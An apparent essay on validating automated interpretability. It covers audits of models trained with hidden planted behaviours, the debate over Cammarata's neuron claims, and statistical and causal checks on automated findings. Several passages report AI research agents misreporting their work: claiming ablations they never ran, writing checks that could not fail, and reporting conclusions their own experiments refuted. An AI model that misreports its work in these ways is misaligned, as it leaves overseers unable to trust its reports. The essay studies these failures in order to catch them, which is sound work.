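Reading transcripts did no better overall. The agent with summaries of test conversations did slightly worse than the agent with no tool, partly because the conversations concentrated on high-stakes sabotage and drew its attention away from other possibilities. The most successful tools put the model in many different situations and let the agent read the responses. For these models, the main difficulty was apparently getting the behaviour to appear, and neither features nor summaries can reveal a behaviour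 on prompts that don't evoke it.

### The noise floor, and how the test model was trained

Szablewski and colleagues give the strongest evidence against searching by features. They trained 61 models with planted behaviours, known as "model organisms", using three harmless quirks and seven training methods. They applied sparse autoencoders to 12 variants of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some favoured Italian food, and others brought up submarines in any military discussion.

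For each variant, they ran 50 prompts unrelated to the quirk and took the top 150 features by either activation or change from the original model. A language model then judged which feature descriptions were related to the quirk.

A judge looking for Italian food will find a few relevant descriptions in almost any list of 150. To estimate how many, Szablewski and colleagues applied the food judge to the submarine models and the submarine judge to the food models. They set a noise floor that only about 5% of such mismatched scores should exceed. When they ranked features by change, the results were:

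| | Best variant | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Italian food | 7.0% of features relevant | 7.5% |
| Submarines | 6.2% of features relevant | 5.7% |

Only one of the 12 variants scored above its floor, which could easily happen by chance. The floors are also imprecise, since each is based on only seven mismatched scores. Szablewski and colleagues concluded that there was too little signal to use and left sparse autoencoders out of their main results.

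The features did better on prompts about relevant subjects. When the prompts concerned military matters without mentioning submarines, all five submarine variants cleared the noise floor for ranking by change, but most of the food variants still did not. An auditor could therefore learn more from the features, but only if she already suspected something about military topics.

This helps explain why OpenAI's search worked and this one didn't. OpenAI ranked features on prompts that brought out the misbehaviour, which was broad. Its dictionary was also more than a hundred times larger than the one Szablewski and colleagues used (2.1 million features against 16,384). They caution that their result applies to one dictionary and to very small models.

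Their main finding is that some test models were much easier to interpret than others with the same quirk, even though the researchers had adjusted the training so that all the variants showed it about equally often. They measured this mostly with other tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led to the right quirk 41% of the time for the directly trained models, but only 16% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating those models' outputs. Variants that learned the quirk as a small part of ordinary training were also usually among the hardest to interpret.

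AuditBench shows a similar dependence. Averaged over all the tools, the agent's success rate was 51% on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. The model in which features helped the agent find the opposition to AI regulation was of the easiest type. Models of the easiest type had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and a real model is unlikely to acquire a fault that way.

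## What is lost when nobody looks at the cases

A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is probably the best-known example of polysemanticity. It belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google released in 2014. Olah and colleagues' *Zoom In* (2020) concluded that even serious investigation would not show every neuron to stand for an understandable concept, because some neurons are polysemantic.

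On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote that paper and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and everyone else had misread the cat-and-car neuron. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he also launched OpenAI's 2023 attempt to describe neurons automatically, so he is disputing conclusions from both his manual and his automated work.

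### One neuron, two readings

Cammarata had seen the grid of images for this neuron hundreds of times. In extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, he describes opening it again and asking for the first time what one thing all the images might show. The answer was a V shape, since a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both taper to a point. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that finding the answer took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

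The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit it, and it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

These extra images are the strongest evidence for the V-shape reading. It implies that some things that are neither cats nor cars should activate the neuron and that some animal faces should not, and the reported cases fit. The pointed look of cats and cars alone could have been a coincidence, since annotators found patterns even for random directions in BERT. At least one case is still unexplained. The original description, which *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes, listed cat legs as well as cat faces and car fronts. A pair of legs can form a V, but somebody would have to test whether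 that is why the neuron responds to them.

An automated pipeline could easily have missed the shape that the cat faces and car fronts share. An explainer given the same images would probably write "cat faces and the fronts of cars", which would score well on a test built from the strongest examples because it describes them accurately. A program that clusters images by subject would put the cats in one group and the cars in another, describe both correctly and report a polysemantic neuron. Neither method would produce a low score that prompted someone to look for a better description.

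Part of the trouble is that people naturally describe InceptionV1's neurons with the names of objects, because the model's task is to name objects. When Cammarata gets stuck on a neuron, he asks himself how he would describe it to someone without using groups of nouns. He reports more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and as far as he knows nobody had noticed them before. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay about his claims, gives an invented example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, among other things. These seem unrelated until someone realises that they all come from Italy.

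Still, people had been looking at the cat-and-car images for years and had even considered whether they shared a concept. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer for newcomers, discusses whether such a neuron might represent something like sleekness. If so, images that strongly activate it should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. The explainer reports that researchers had run experiments like this and found only cats and cars.

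That is a reasonable way to test for sleekness, but it does not test an idea nobody has proposed. If the images contained only cats and cars, they would also count against the V shape. Either the experiments produced too few kinds of image, or the people looking at them sorted pointed things into the two categories they already had in mind. Either way, they inspected examples and still got the wrong answer.

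### The "pr" neuron

Cammarata's other example comes from a frontier language model, where he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses containing Base64 and to some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. Translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

Nobody would see in the raw examples that two Base64 strings contain the same letters, because Base64 encodes text three bytes at a time and the same letters look different depending on where they fall in each group of three. For example, "profile" becomes cHJvZmlsZQ== and "improve" becomes aW1wcm92ZQ==. The letters "pr" are in "cHJ" in the first string and "1wcm" in the second.

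It would be easy to see a false pattern here, because "pr" is common in English and a long address will often contain it by chance. The test is whether the neuron activates on the characters that encode "pr" and stays inactive on addresses without it.

This case is weaker evidence for the value of human inspection than the V shape. Decoding solved it, and a program can do that instantly. A language model can also read Bengali, which most interpretability researchers can't. Cammarata's contribution was deciding to keep going when "polysemantic" would have been an acceptable answer.

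### How many neurons have one job

Most of the excitement about the essay came from its figures:

| | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Examined | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| Criterion | A short automatic description predicts activations well | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
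| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

A neuron's poles are the positive and negative ends of its activity. Cammarata estimates that 7% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have two related jobs and that he does not yet understand 2–4%. Head Topics notes that these shares depend on where he sets the thresholds.

The columns measure different things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron passed in 2023 if GPT-4 could write a short description that captured more than half of the variance in its activations. Of the 307,200 neurons, 5,203 (1.7%) passed, which is presumably the source of Cammarata's figure. Half the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between predicted and real activations.

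The criterion in 2026 was whether a neuron has one main meaning, and the rest of its activity could count as offshoots. One of Cammarata's example neurons first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this process recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role spreads from one pattern to related ones during training. This neuron can count as having one main meaning, but under the earlier criterion the description "iy" would fail on every "do it yourself". To avoid this, GPT-4 would have had to identify how all the patterns were related and fit that into a short phrase.

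So some neurons could have moved from failing to passing without anyone understanding them better. Others probably passed because Cammarata had much better AI tools than in 2023. Running the 2023 test on the new descriptions would be the simplest way to separate the two effects. Sampling error is a smaller concern, because a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points either way.

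If 90% of Qwen's poles pass, both poles pass in between 80% and 90% of its neurons, depending on how often the failures fall on the same neuron. The two poles of one neuron might also have quite different functions. As thezvi puts it, the field did not get an "apples-to-apples jump" from 1.7% to 90%.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he separates his observations from his proposed explanations and speculation. He promised a technical paper with the language-model experiments, but it had not appeared when the press covered the essay in October. Until it is published, other researchers cannot check how he decided that a neuron had one main function.

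### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

This is partly a disagreement about what counts as one concept. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, an earlier argument based on exploring GPT-2 XL, compares neurons to the word "gate". To people whose culture has separate concepts for gates for people and gates for vehicles, the English word might seem to have two unrelated meanings. Cammarata similarly says that calling a neuron polysemantic is often more a claim about the observer than about the neuron.

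This is partly right, but it makes the thesis hard to refute. Exame quotes him as writing that almost the whole network is interpretable if we look closely enough. Any failure to find a neuron's single concept can then be put down to not looking closely enough. It is better to judge a description by whether it lets you predict what the neuron will do on inputs you have not seen. "V shape" is a better guide than "cats and cars" to how the first neuron responds to a bullet train. For the other neuron, "iy" is a poor guide to the response to "do it yourself", though the two are naturally linked.

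A revision to the essay on 30 October partly addresses Nanda's objection, though Cammarata may not have intended it as a reply. It clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. To predict the neuron's activation on ordinary photographs, a researcher therefore needs to know about cats and cars as well as the V shape.

Nanda also worries that even if we understand some of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that we understand all of it. In his example, as Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a neuron for socks. The example is silly, but the difficulty is real, because you can learn little from a neuron's top-activating images about what it contributes in combination with thousands of others. Finding that out requires the circuit work that agents still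 do poorly.

Explaining away a famous polysemantic neuron also does not show that a model lacks superposition, which means representing more features than it has dimensions. If superposition occurs, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, but a neuron can also look polysemantic for other reasons, such as a bad description.

InceptionV1, the most closely inspected model in the field, is a counterexample. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, an automated method, to the model's early layers and found curve detectors that researchers had missed in years of inspecting neurons. These detectors may span several neurons, as the Arabic-script feature does.

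In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report evidence that partly supports each side. They looked for concepts that seem unrelated but interfere with each other inside a model, and found strange overlaps that two small models shared. Interventions based on these overlaps also shifted the predictions of larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, in predictable ways. The overlaps are therefore not random, which is what Cammarata would expect. But Gong and colleagues call the associations "not-fully-intelligible", so a model can group things systematically even when people have no concept for the group.

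Finally, the essay is about neurons, and a language model has other parts. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect one tool to work for all of them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need other methods for attention and for the main stream of activations that runs between layers.

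### Unexpected hypotheses

The clearest loss is the chance to notice something nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* gives an older example from image models. Researchers at OpenAI and Google made maps from hundreds of thousands of activations, and one map showed how a model distinguishes woks from frying pans. Most of the differences were expected, such as frying pans being squarer and woks being rounder and deeper, but the map also showed noodles. The model seemed to treat noodles as evidence for a wok. The researchers tested this by adding noodles to the corner of an image, which fooled the model 45% of the time.

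A program could also have found the noodles by ranking every feature by its effect on the score for "wok". Noodles would be near the top, along with roundness, but the list wouldn't show that one of these is a mistake. A person knows that a wok is still a wok with no food in it, so they recognise at once that the model has learned how woks tend to be photographed. An automated search would have to get that knowledge from a language model that reads the list or from a criterion that someone wrote in advance.

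The criterion also has to be broad enough. If a company asks an agent to check whether its image model confuses pans by shape, the agent can do that perfectly without reporting whether noodles in the image also affect the model's answer.

### Odd cases in the tail

A pipeline is most likely to leave out weak and unusual examples. *Curve Detectors* set out to show that InceptionV1's curve detector neurons have no second function, so it classified images at many levels of activation, not just the strongest. It reports that weak activations came from edges and angles, which fit the way the model detects curves, and concludes that any second function would have to be rare.

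How rare a use can be and still be noticed depends on how many cases someone reads. If a second use makes up 1% of a neuron's active examples, a person has to read about 300 random ones to have a 95% chance of seeing it, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An explainer that gets 40 random examples has a 33% chance of getting at least one example of that use, or an 87% chance if the use makes up 5% of active examples.

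A good average score does not reveal the omission either. A description that misses the 5% use but is otherwise perfect has a balanced accuracy of 0.975. But for an alarm meant to detect harmful requests, the missing 5% might be the only requests in a particular language.

Reading individual cases also lets researchers find things they were not looking for, such as the duplicate diary entries in the Diplomacy study.

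### Errors in the data and the code

A fault in a pipeline usually produces a number that looks normal. The formula that missed DNA with spaces, for example, would have given a good feature a poor score if nobody had read the cases where the two disagreed.

A person can sometimes spot a bad automatic description at a glance. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, gives several automatic descriptions for one feature of Qwen3-32B. One, from a small Gemini model, is just "the impact, the most, the risks". GPT-5 mini described the same feature as one for common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". If GPT-5 mini is right, Gemini listed three phrases without identifying the word they share, "the", as the pattern. A program that stores descriptions by the million will treat Gemini's list like any other description.

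These faults don't justify trusting people's labels instead, since an agent's experiments first cast doubt on the "previous-token head" in Pythia. The important step is checking the examples behind the score, whether a person or an agent does it.

### Descriptions that are too neat

Experienced researchers learn to distrust a description that sounds too good. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example from sparse autoencoders, where an early success was a feature for "God" in a tiny language model. When people later examined such features more closely, many turned out to be much vaguer than their labels. A feature that people thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to the idea.

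Fluent writing makes the problem worse, because a language model's description is worded just as confidently when the evidence is poor. On another Neuronpedia page, GPT-3.5 Turbo's label for a feature of GPT-2 small is "proper nouns related to the keyword 'Car'", while GPT-4o mini's label is the concept of "Carpi" or variations of it. Either label looks plausible alone, so a reader who sees only one has no reason to check whether the feature responds to "Carson".

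The same caution applies to Cammarata's own descriptions. One of his neurons supposedly tracks the righteousness someone feels when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative, and he says neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common. He may well be right, but the description combines a feeling, a price, a comparison and an outcome, and a set of 20 examples might share all four even though the neuron responds to only one. Useful test cases would be a bargain that breaks, an expensive product that works, and a bargain that works but leaves its owner feeling nothing.

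Human and automatic descriptions are hard to compare directly because each does badly by the other's standard. Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected many automatic descriptions after checking them by hand, but the human experts' descriptions scored worse on automatic tests, in at least one case apparently because the scorer handled a fuller description badly. Researchers who keep only the highest-scoring descriptions may well lose the qualifications that a careful reader added.

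### Whether stronger models will make these judgements

An obvious objection is that avoiding these losses doesn't require a human reader. Models keep improving, and a good enough one could itself investigate the V shape.

Automation has considerable advantages. Cammarata used modern AI tools to reread GPT-2 XL's neurons, and *The Beauty of Something Grown* predicts that frontier agents will do much of the work if this kind of analysis spreads. Once someone has thought to ask for one shared concept, or to ban nouns, an agent can repeat the question for every neuron in a model with almost no effort, while a person would need centuries. An agent can also decode every Base64 string it finds, even if it has no reason to suspect that the string matters. Some agents are already suitably skeptical, as Claude Opus 5 was when it tested its cat feature on "Copycat killer".

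But the same Claude model submitted a feature as a Portuguese feature even though its own experiment had refuted this, and a pipeline would record that conclusion as no less certain than any other.

An agent's memory of the literature is another problem. The cat-and-car neuron was a textbook example of polysemanticity for six years, so a language model trained on that literature has probably read many times that the images that activate the neuron have nothing in common. An agent that remembers this, as Claude remembered the Mary-and-John circuit, might be slower than anyone to question the established interpretation. Cammarata had the same problem because he had helped write the textbook example, and he took years to overcome it.

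If an explainer is scored on images of cats and cars, replacing "cats and cars" with "V shape" won't raise its score and could lower it, because a scorer given only "V shape" may not recognise every cat. A stronger explainer will get higher scores, but it won't necessarily be better at noticing that the test images are too narrow. The researchers who design the pipeline would have to reward surprising descriptions that hold up on new kinds of input, and then the explainer might find more of them.

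Researchers could test how far current models have got by showing the neuron's images to a model whose training ended before the essay appeared, without saying where they came from. They could count how often it proposes the V shape when asked to describe the images, and how often when asked what one thing they share. They should also show it a mixture of images from two unrelated neurons. A model that finds a convincing common theme in the mixture just as easily has not made the judgement that Cammarata made, even if it gets the V shape right.

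## How to validate automated findings

Many checks on automated findings involve running the pipeline where there is nothing to find and counting how often it reports a finding. For example, researchers can test it on a mixture of images from two unrelated neurons, which has no real common theme.

A finding can be wrong in several ways, and each needs its own check. Suppose the company with the customer service model searches a dictionary of 131,072 features for changes since the model's last update. Its pipeline reports that a feature labelled "promises a refund" has become more active and now makes the model promise more refunds. The increase could be due to chance. The label could be wrong, or could fit for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. The feature might accompany the promises without causing them. The code might not have run the experiment described in the pipeline's report.

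### Correcting for the size of the search

The cheapest check needs only a count of the tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has really changed. If the company keeps every feature with a p-value below 0.01, it should expect this many false hits even if the update did nothing:

131,072 × 0.01 ≈ 1,311

Now suppose that 50 features really changed and that the test has 80% power, meaning that it detects each real change with a probability of 0.8. The company gets 40 real hits and about 1,310 false ones, so the share of its hits that are real is

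40 / (40 + 1,310) ≈ 3%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit at 5% or less, the company should require a p-value below 0.05 / 131,072, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. But a standard two-sided test that had 80% power to detect an effect at the old threshold has only about 5% at the new one, so the company would find two or three of the 50 real changes. It would need about three times as much data to get back to 80%.

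The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni's. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k / 131,072, and keeps the first k features. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the features it keeps will be false hits. When 40 features pass, its threshold is 40 times higher than Bonferroni's.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment that deliberately skipped this step. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The paper repeats the experiment on a BERT model with random weights. It compares the model's activations on 300 film-review sentences with whether each review was positive,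 and several comparisons fall below p = 0.05.

A company has to count every test it runs, including the ones it doesn't report. If an agent tries 20 sets of prompts, with about 130,000 tests per set, and presents only the most striking result, the company has to count all 2.6 million tests.

Correcting for multiple tests only guards against findings that are due to chance. If the updated model writes longer answers, thousands of features may become more active for that reason, with tiny p-values. Similarly, a simple classifier trained on the random BERT's activations predicts whether a review is positive better than chance. This is probably because even a random network gives "awful" and "superb" different activations, so the pattern the classifier found is real but comes from the words, not from anything the model learned.

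### Random networks

To find out which results depend on learning, researchers can run the same pipeline on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions:

- the normal trained model
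- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random numbers for every token, so that the same word never looks the same twice

They trained sparse autoencoders on each version with 100 million tokens of text. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

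In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The autoencoders also often reconstructed the activations of both versions similarly well. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores can distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap shrank as the models grew, so the scores are least informative for the largest models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

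A probable explanation is that text already has the structure that autoencoders detect. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has its own embedding, and a random network may preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to find it. The resulting feature is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues show with toy models that random networks can preserve or even strengthen such structure, but they leave open which effect is more important.

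They did find a measure that separates the two kinds of network. Let pᵢ be the share of a feature's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token i. The entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if the feature is active on only one token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, since the control, which has no consistent words, had high entropy throughout.

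Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned anything extra from a trained model. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra, and they tested only one family of models, one collection of text and one explainer.

The company can use the same comparison for a single feature. A random version of its model might well contain a feature that is active on the word "refund" and gets a similar label, but that feature would probably stay inactive on "we'll send your money back". If the company's feature is active on both, it has passed a test that the random model's feature would probably fail.

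The right control depends on the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests alternatives such as randomising just one block of the network or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Since the company wants to know what an update changed, its best control is the old model given a similar update on data that never mentions refunds.

Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder and leave the model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. Descriptions of these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder of the same design. In another design, the constraint lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.85 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

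Each direction could move considerably from its random starting point, because it only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that point. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it could also have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions could not move at all, reconstruction fell to 0.58. The near-match in description scores therefore shows that these scores are insensitive to large changes in the directions, but it doesn't prove that random directions are as good as learned ones.

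### Models with known answers

Researchers can test a pipeline for false positives by running it on a random network. To test whether it misses real mechanisms, they need a model whose workings they already know.

Tracr, a compiler, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every component has a known function, but the weights look quite unlike those of a trained model. InterpBench retrains such models until their weights and activations look more natural, and researchers have used it to test both circuit-finding methods and HyVE. In FIND, the task is to describe black-box functions, which need not come from a neural network.

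Researchers can test a method for finding features on activations they generate from known features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these, BatchTopK, found only three.

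They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A company looking for a feature that is active in one answer out of a thousand therefore could not tell from a good reconstruction score whether the feature was missing.

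Researchers can also use known answers to test the measures they use to compare autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines the measures in SAEBench, a standard test suite. One of them, spurious correlation removal, starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It then switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with known features and found that the autoencoders that recovered those features better tended to score worse when the test switched off many features at once.

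Chanin could not use known-answer models to test automatic description scores, because artificial features don't mean anything that a language model could describe. Known-answer models are generally least useful for validating interpretation that depends most on understanding what text means.

Artificial test cases may also not resemble natural models. InterpBench's training penalises any contribution from components outside the intended circuit. Ordinary training has no such penalty and can produce untidier circuits, such as the one with backup heads in GPT-2 small. Gemini's success on HyVE's artificial circuits didn't carry over to the Llama circuit. The artificial features in Korznikov and colleagues' test are independent of each other, while real concepts often occur together. How researchers plant a behaviour in a model also affects how easy it is to find.

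I would treat a method's failure on a simple model where the answer is known as strong evidence against the method, and a success only as a reason to try it on a harder model. I would also make new models for each test, since an agent may have memorized the answers to published ones.

### Predictions on fresh data

The company should next test whether a finding that has survived so far predicts something about data that wasn't used to produce it. It should fix the finding's description and measure before it collects new conversations, because otherwise it can adjust them to fit the new data.

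This step is very effective against luck. Suppose that the company skipped the corrections and has its 1,350 hits at p < 0.01, of which 40 are real. It tests only these on new conversations, with the same threshold and the same power. Of the 1,310 false hits, about 13 pass again. Of the 40 real ones, 32 pass. The share of hits that are real rises from 3% to

32 / (32 + 13) ≈ 71%

Testing a finding on new data doesn't catch errors that the new data share with the old. If the updated model's customers ask about refunds more often than the old model's did, the feature will be more active in the second sample too. Giving both versions of the model the same prompts removes this problem. Taking some of the prompts from a different source guards against the illusion described in "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT", where a neuron seemed to encode different concepts in different datasets.

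The company should predict both what will activate the feature and what won't. It can write messages that promise refunds in unusual words, which should activate the feature, and messages that mention refunds without promising any, which should not. If some real promises fail to activate it, the company still has to work out whether the label is too broad or the feature has low sensitivity.

### Ablation and steering

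None of this shows that the feature causes the promises. To test that, the company should write down what it expects to happen when it suppresses the feature, and then suppress it. If the finding is right, the model will promise fewer refunds but still explain the returns policy correctly. Amplifying the feature should make the model promise more refunds.

The experiment needs a control, because almost any large change to a model's activations changes its output. The company can suppress other features that are about as active, or add random directions of the same size. In one case, an agent studied how a model recognises questions it can't answer, and reported a circuit as important for this. Removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The effect might have looked impressive alone, but the comparison contradicts the agent's conclusion.

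A successful intervention can also be misleading. A test called RAVEL changes the features active on "Paris" to their values on "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan. Other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris, should stay the same. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, a normal autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this test. An autoencoder with random, fixed directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62, and one whose directions could move but had to stay near their starting points did at least as well as the normal one.

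The test does detect some of what training adds, but a dictionary of random directions achieves most of the same score. RAVEL learns which features to swap, and with 73,728 to choose from, it can often find a combination that has the desired effect. Success is evidence about that combination, so to test the label of the refund feature, the company has to change that feature alone.

Negative results are also ambiguous. Suppressing the refund feature might change nothing because another component takes over, as the backup heads do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and argues that it makes causal explanations too easy to find, since several incompatible explanations can pass the same test. It recommends more targeted interventions. For example, the company could suppress the feature together with its suspected backup, or check whether suppressing the feature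 affects promises of refunds but not of replacements.

### Repeating the training

Researchers can repeat a result at several levels. The easiest is to score the same autoencoder again. Chanin did this five times with a widely used autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as which features the test samples. Automatic descriptions scored 0.839 on average, with a standard deviation s of 0.004. For two single scores to differ reliably, the gap must exceed

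3.93 × s ≈ 0.016

The 0.02 gap between Korznikov and colleagues' normal and near-random autoencoders is barely larger than this, and it comes from a single run with a smaller model as the judge.

Retraining the autoencoder adds more variation. Chanin trained four similar variants of one design with three seeds each. On nine of the measures, a different variant scored best under each seed. A researcher who trained each variant only once would have reported a best variant on those measures that was determined mostly by luck.

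For a claim about one feature, the important question is whether the feature itself comes back. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They paired up the features of the two autoencoders twice, once by input direction and once by output direction. A feature had a counterpart if both pairings agreed, and a close match if both cosine similarities were also at least 0.7. For two designs trained on Gemma 2 2B, they found:

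| Training tokens | ReLU: counterpart | ReLU: close match | BatchTopK: counterpart | BatchTopK: close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Meanwhile, the autoencoders trained on little data already did about as well as the reference on reconstruction and several other standard measures. Good average scores therefore don't guarantee that a particular feature will reappear.

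Even when a feature has a counterpart, the two may not represent the same concept. One feature in the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens seemed to concern medical topics, especially cancer, while its counterpart in the reference autoencoder seemed to concern mathematical expressions and code. The only pair with practically the same description, comparative words followed by "than", had a similarity above 0.8.

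These runs used different amounts of data, so the figures reflect both the effect of having less data and any disagreement that two full-sized runs would show anyway. Ghosh and colleagues cite other work on that disagreement. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and that groups of them cover the same parts of the activation space in each run. If so, the model's representations may be stable even when autoencoders divide them into different features.

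The company cares about refunds rather than one direction in one dictionary, so it can train a few more autoencoders and check each for a feature, or small group of features, that responds to the same messages and has the same effect when suppressed. If it finds none, it would be unwise to build an alarm on the original feature.

### Checking the code behind the report

All these checks assume that someone carried them out as described. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) gave examples of agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code contained none. One agent's code for validating a circuit only checked whether each component was on the list of components it had been given, so the check could hardly fail.

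Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, a paper that Tan co-wrote, present an evaluator called MechEvalAgent that looks for such problems. It runs on Claude Code and reads the plan, code, data and report of a study. It then works through a checklist with three parts:

- Coherence: the conclusions match the results, the code follows the plan, and the report justifies its choices and gives error bars or significance tests.
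- Reproducibility: the code runs and does the calculation it is supposed to do, and a fresh agent that hasn't seen the report gets the same results.
- Generalisability: the finding holds for at least one other model and one new input, and any new method works on a similar task.

Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator on 30 studies. Agents produced 20 of them, half by replicating published work and half by investigating open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were repositories that human researchers had published with their papers. The evaluator examined each study three times, and an item passed only if it passed all three times.

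Over 90% of the studies failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. A reproducibility failure can be as minor as a repeated block of code or a crash that the agent fixed in its next block. The most common coherence failure, giving neither error bars nor significance tests for the main results, was more serious. It occurred in all 20 studies by agents and in four of the ten by people. An agent that searches thousands of features and never reports uncertainty will produce many of the false hits calculated above.

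MechEvalAgent found some failures only by running the code. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the evaluator got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. In another study, the agent looked for the Mary-and-John circuit and concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result.

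People applied the same checklist to the same studies, averaging 2.2 hours per study. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that people had missed. The 20 that only people found tended to require interpretation. In one study, an agent had reported an effect of +0.13 for a neuron as if it applied to the whole task, when it came from only one part. When Bai and colleagues removed the evaluator's access to the code, or its ability to run it, its agreement with people fell from over 80% to about 45%. It mostly erred by marking too many items as failed.

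Some of the 51 extra failures may not be oversights. The automated evaluator and the human evaluators disagreed most about what counts as redundant code, which is a matter of taste. The human evaluators were three of the paper's authors, and each study had only one human evaluator.

The generalisability checks are the least demanding, since a single example is enough to pass. In some cases, the evaluator confirmed only that early layers play a similar role in another model, which the human experts considered insufficient. Tan says even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise.

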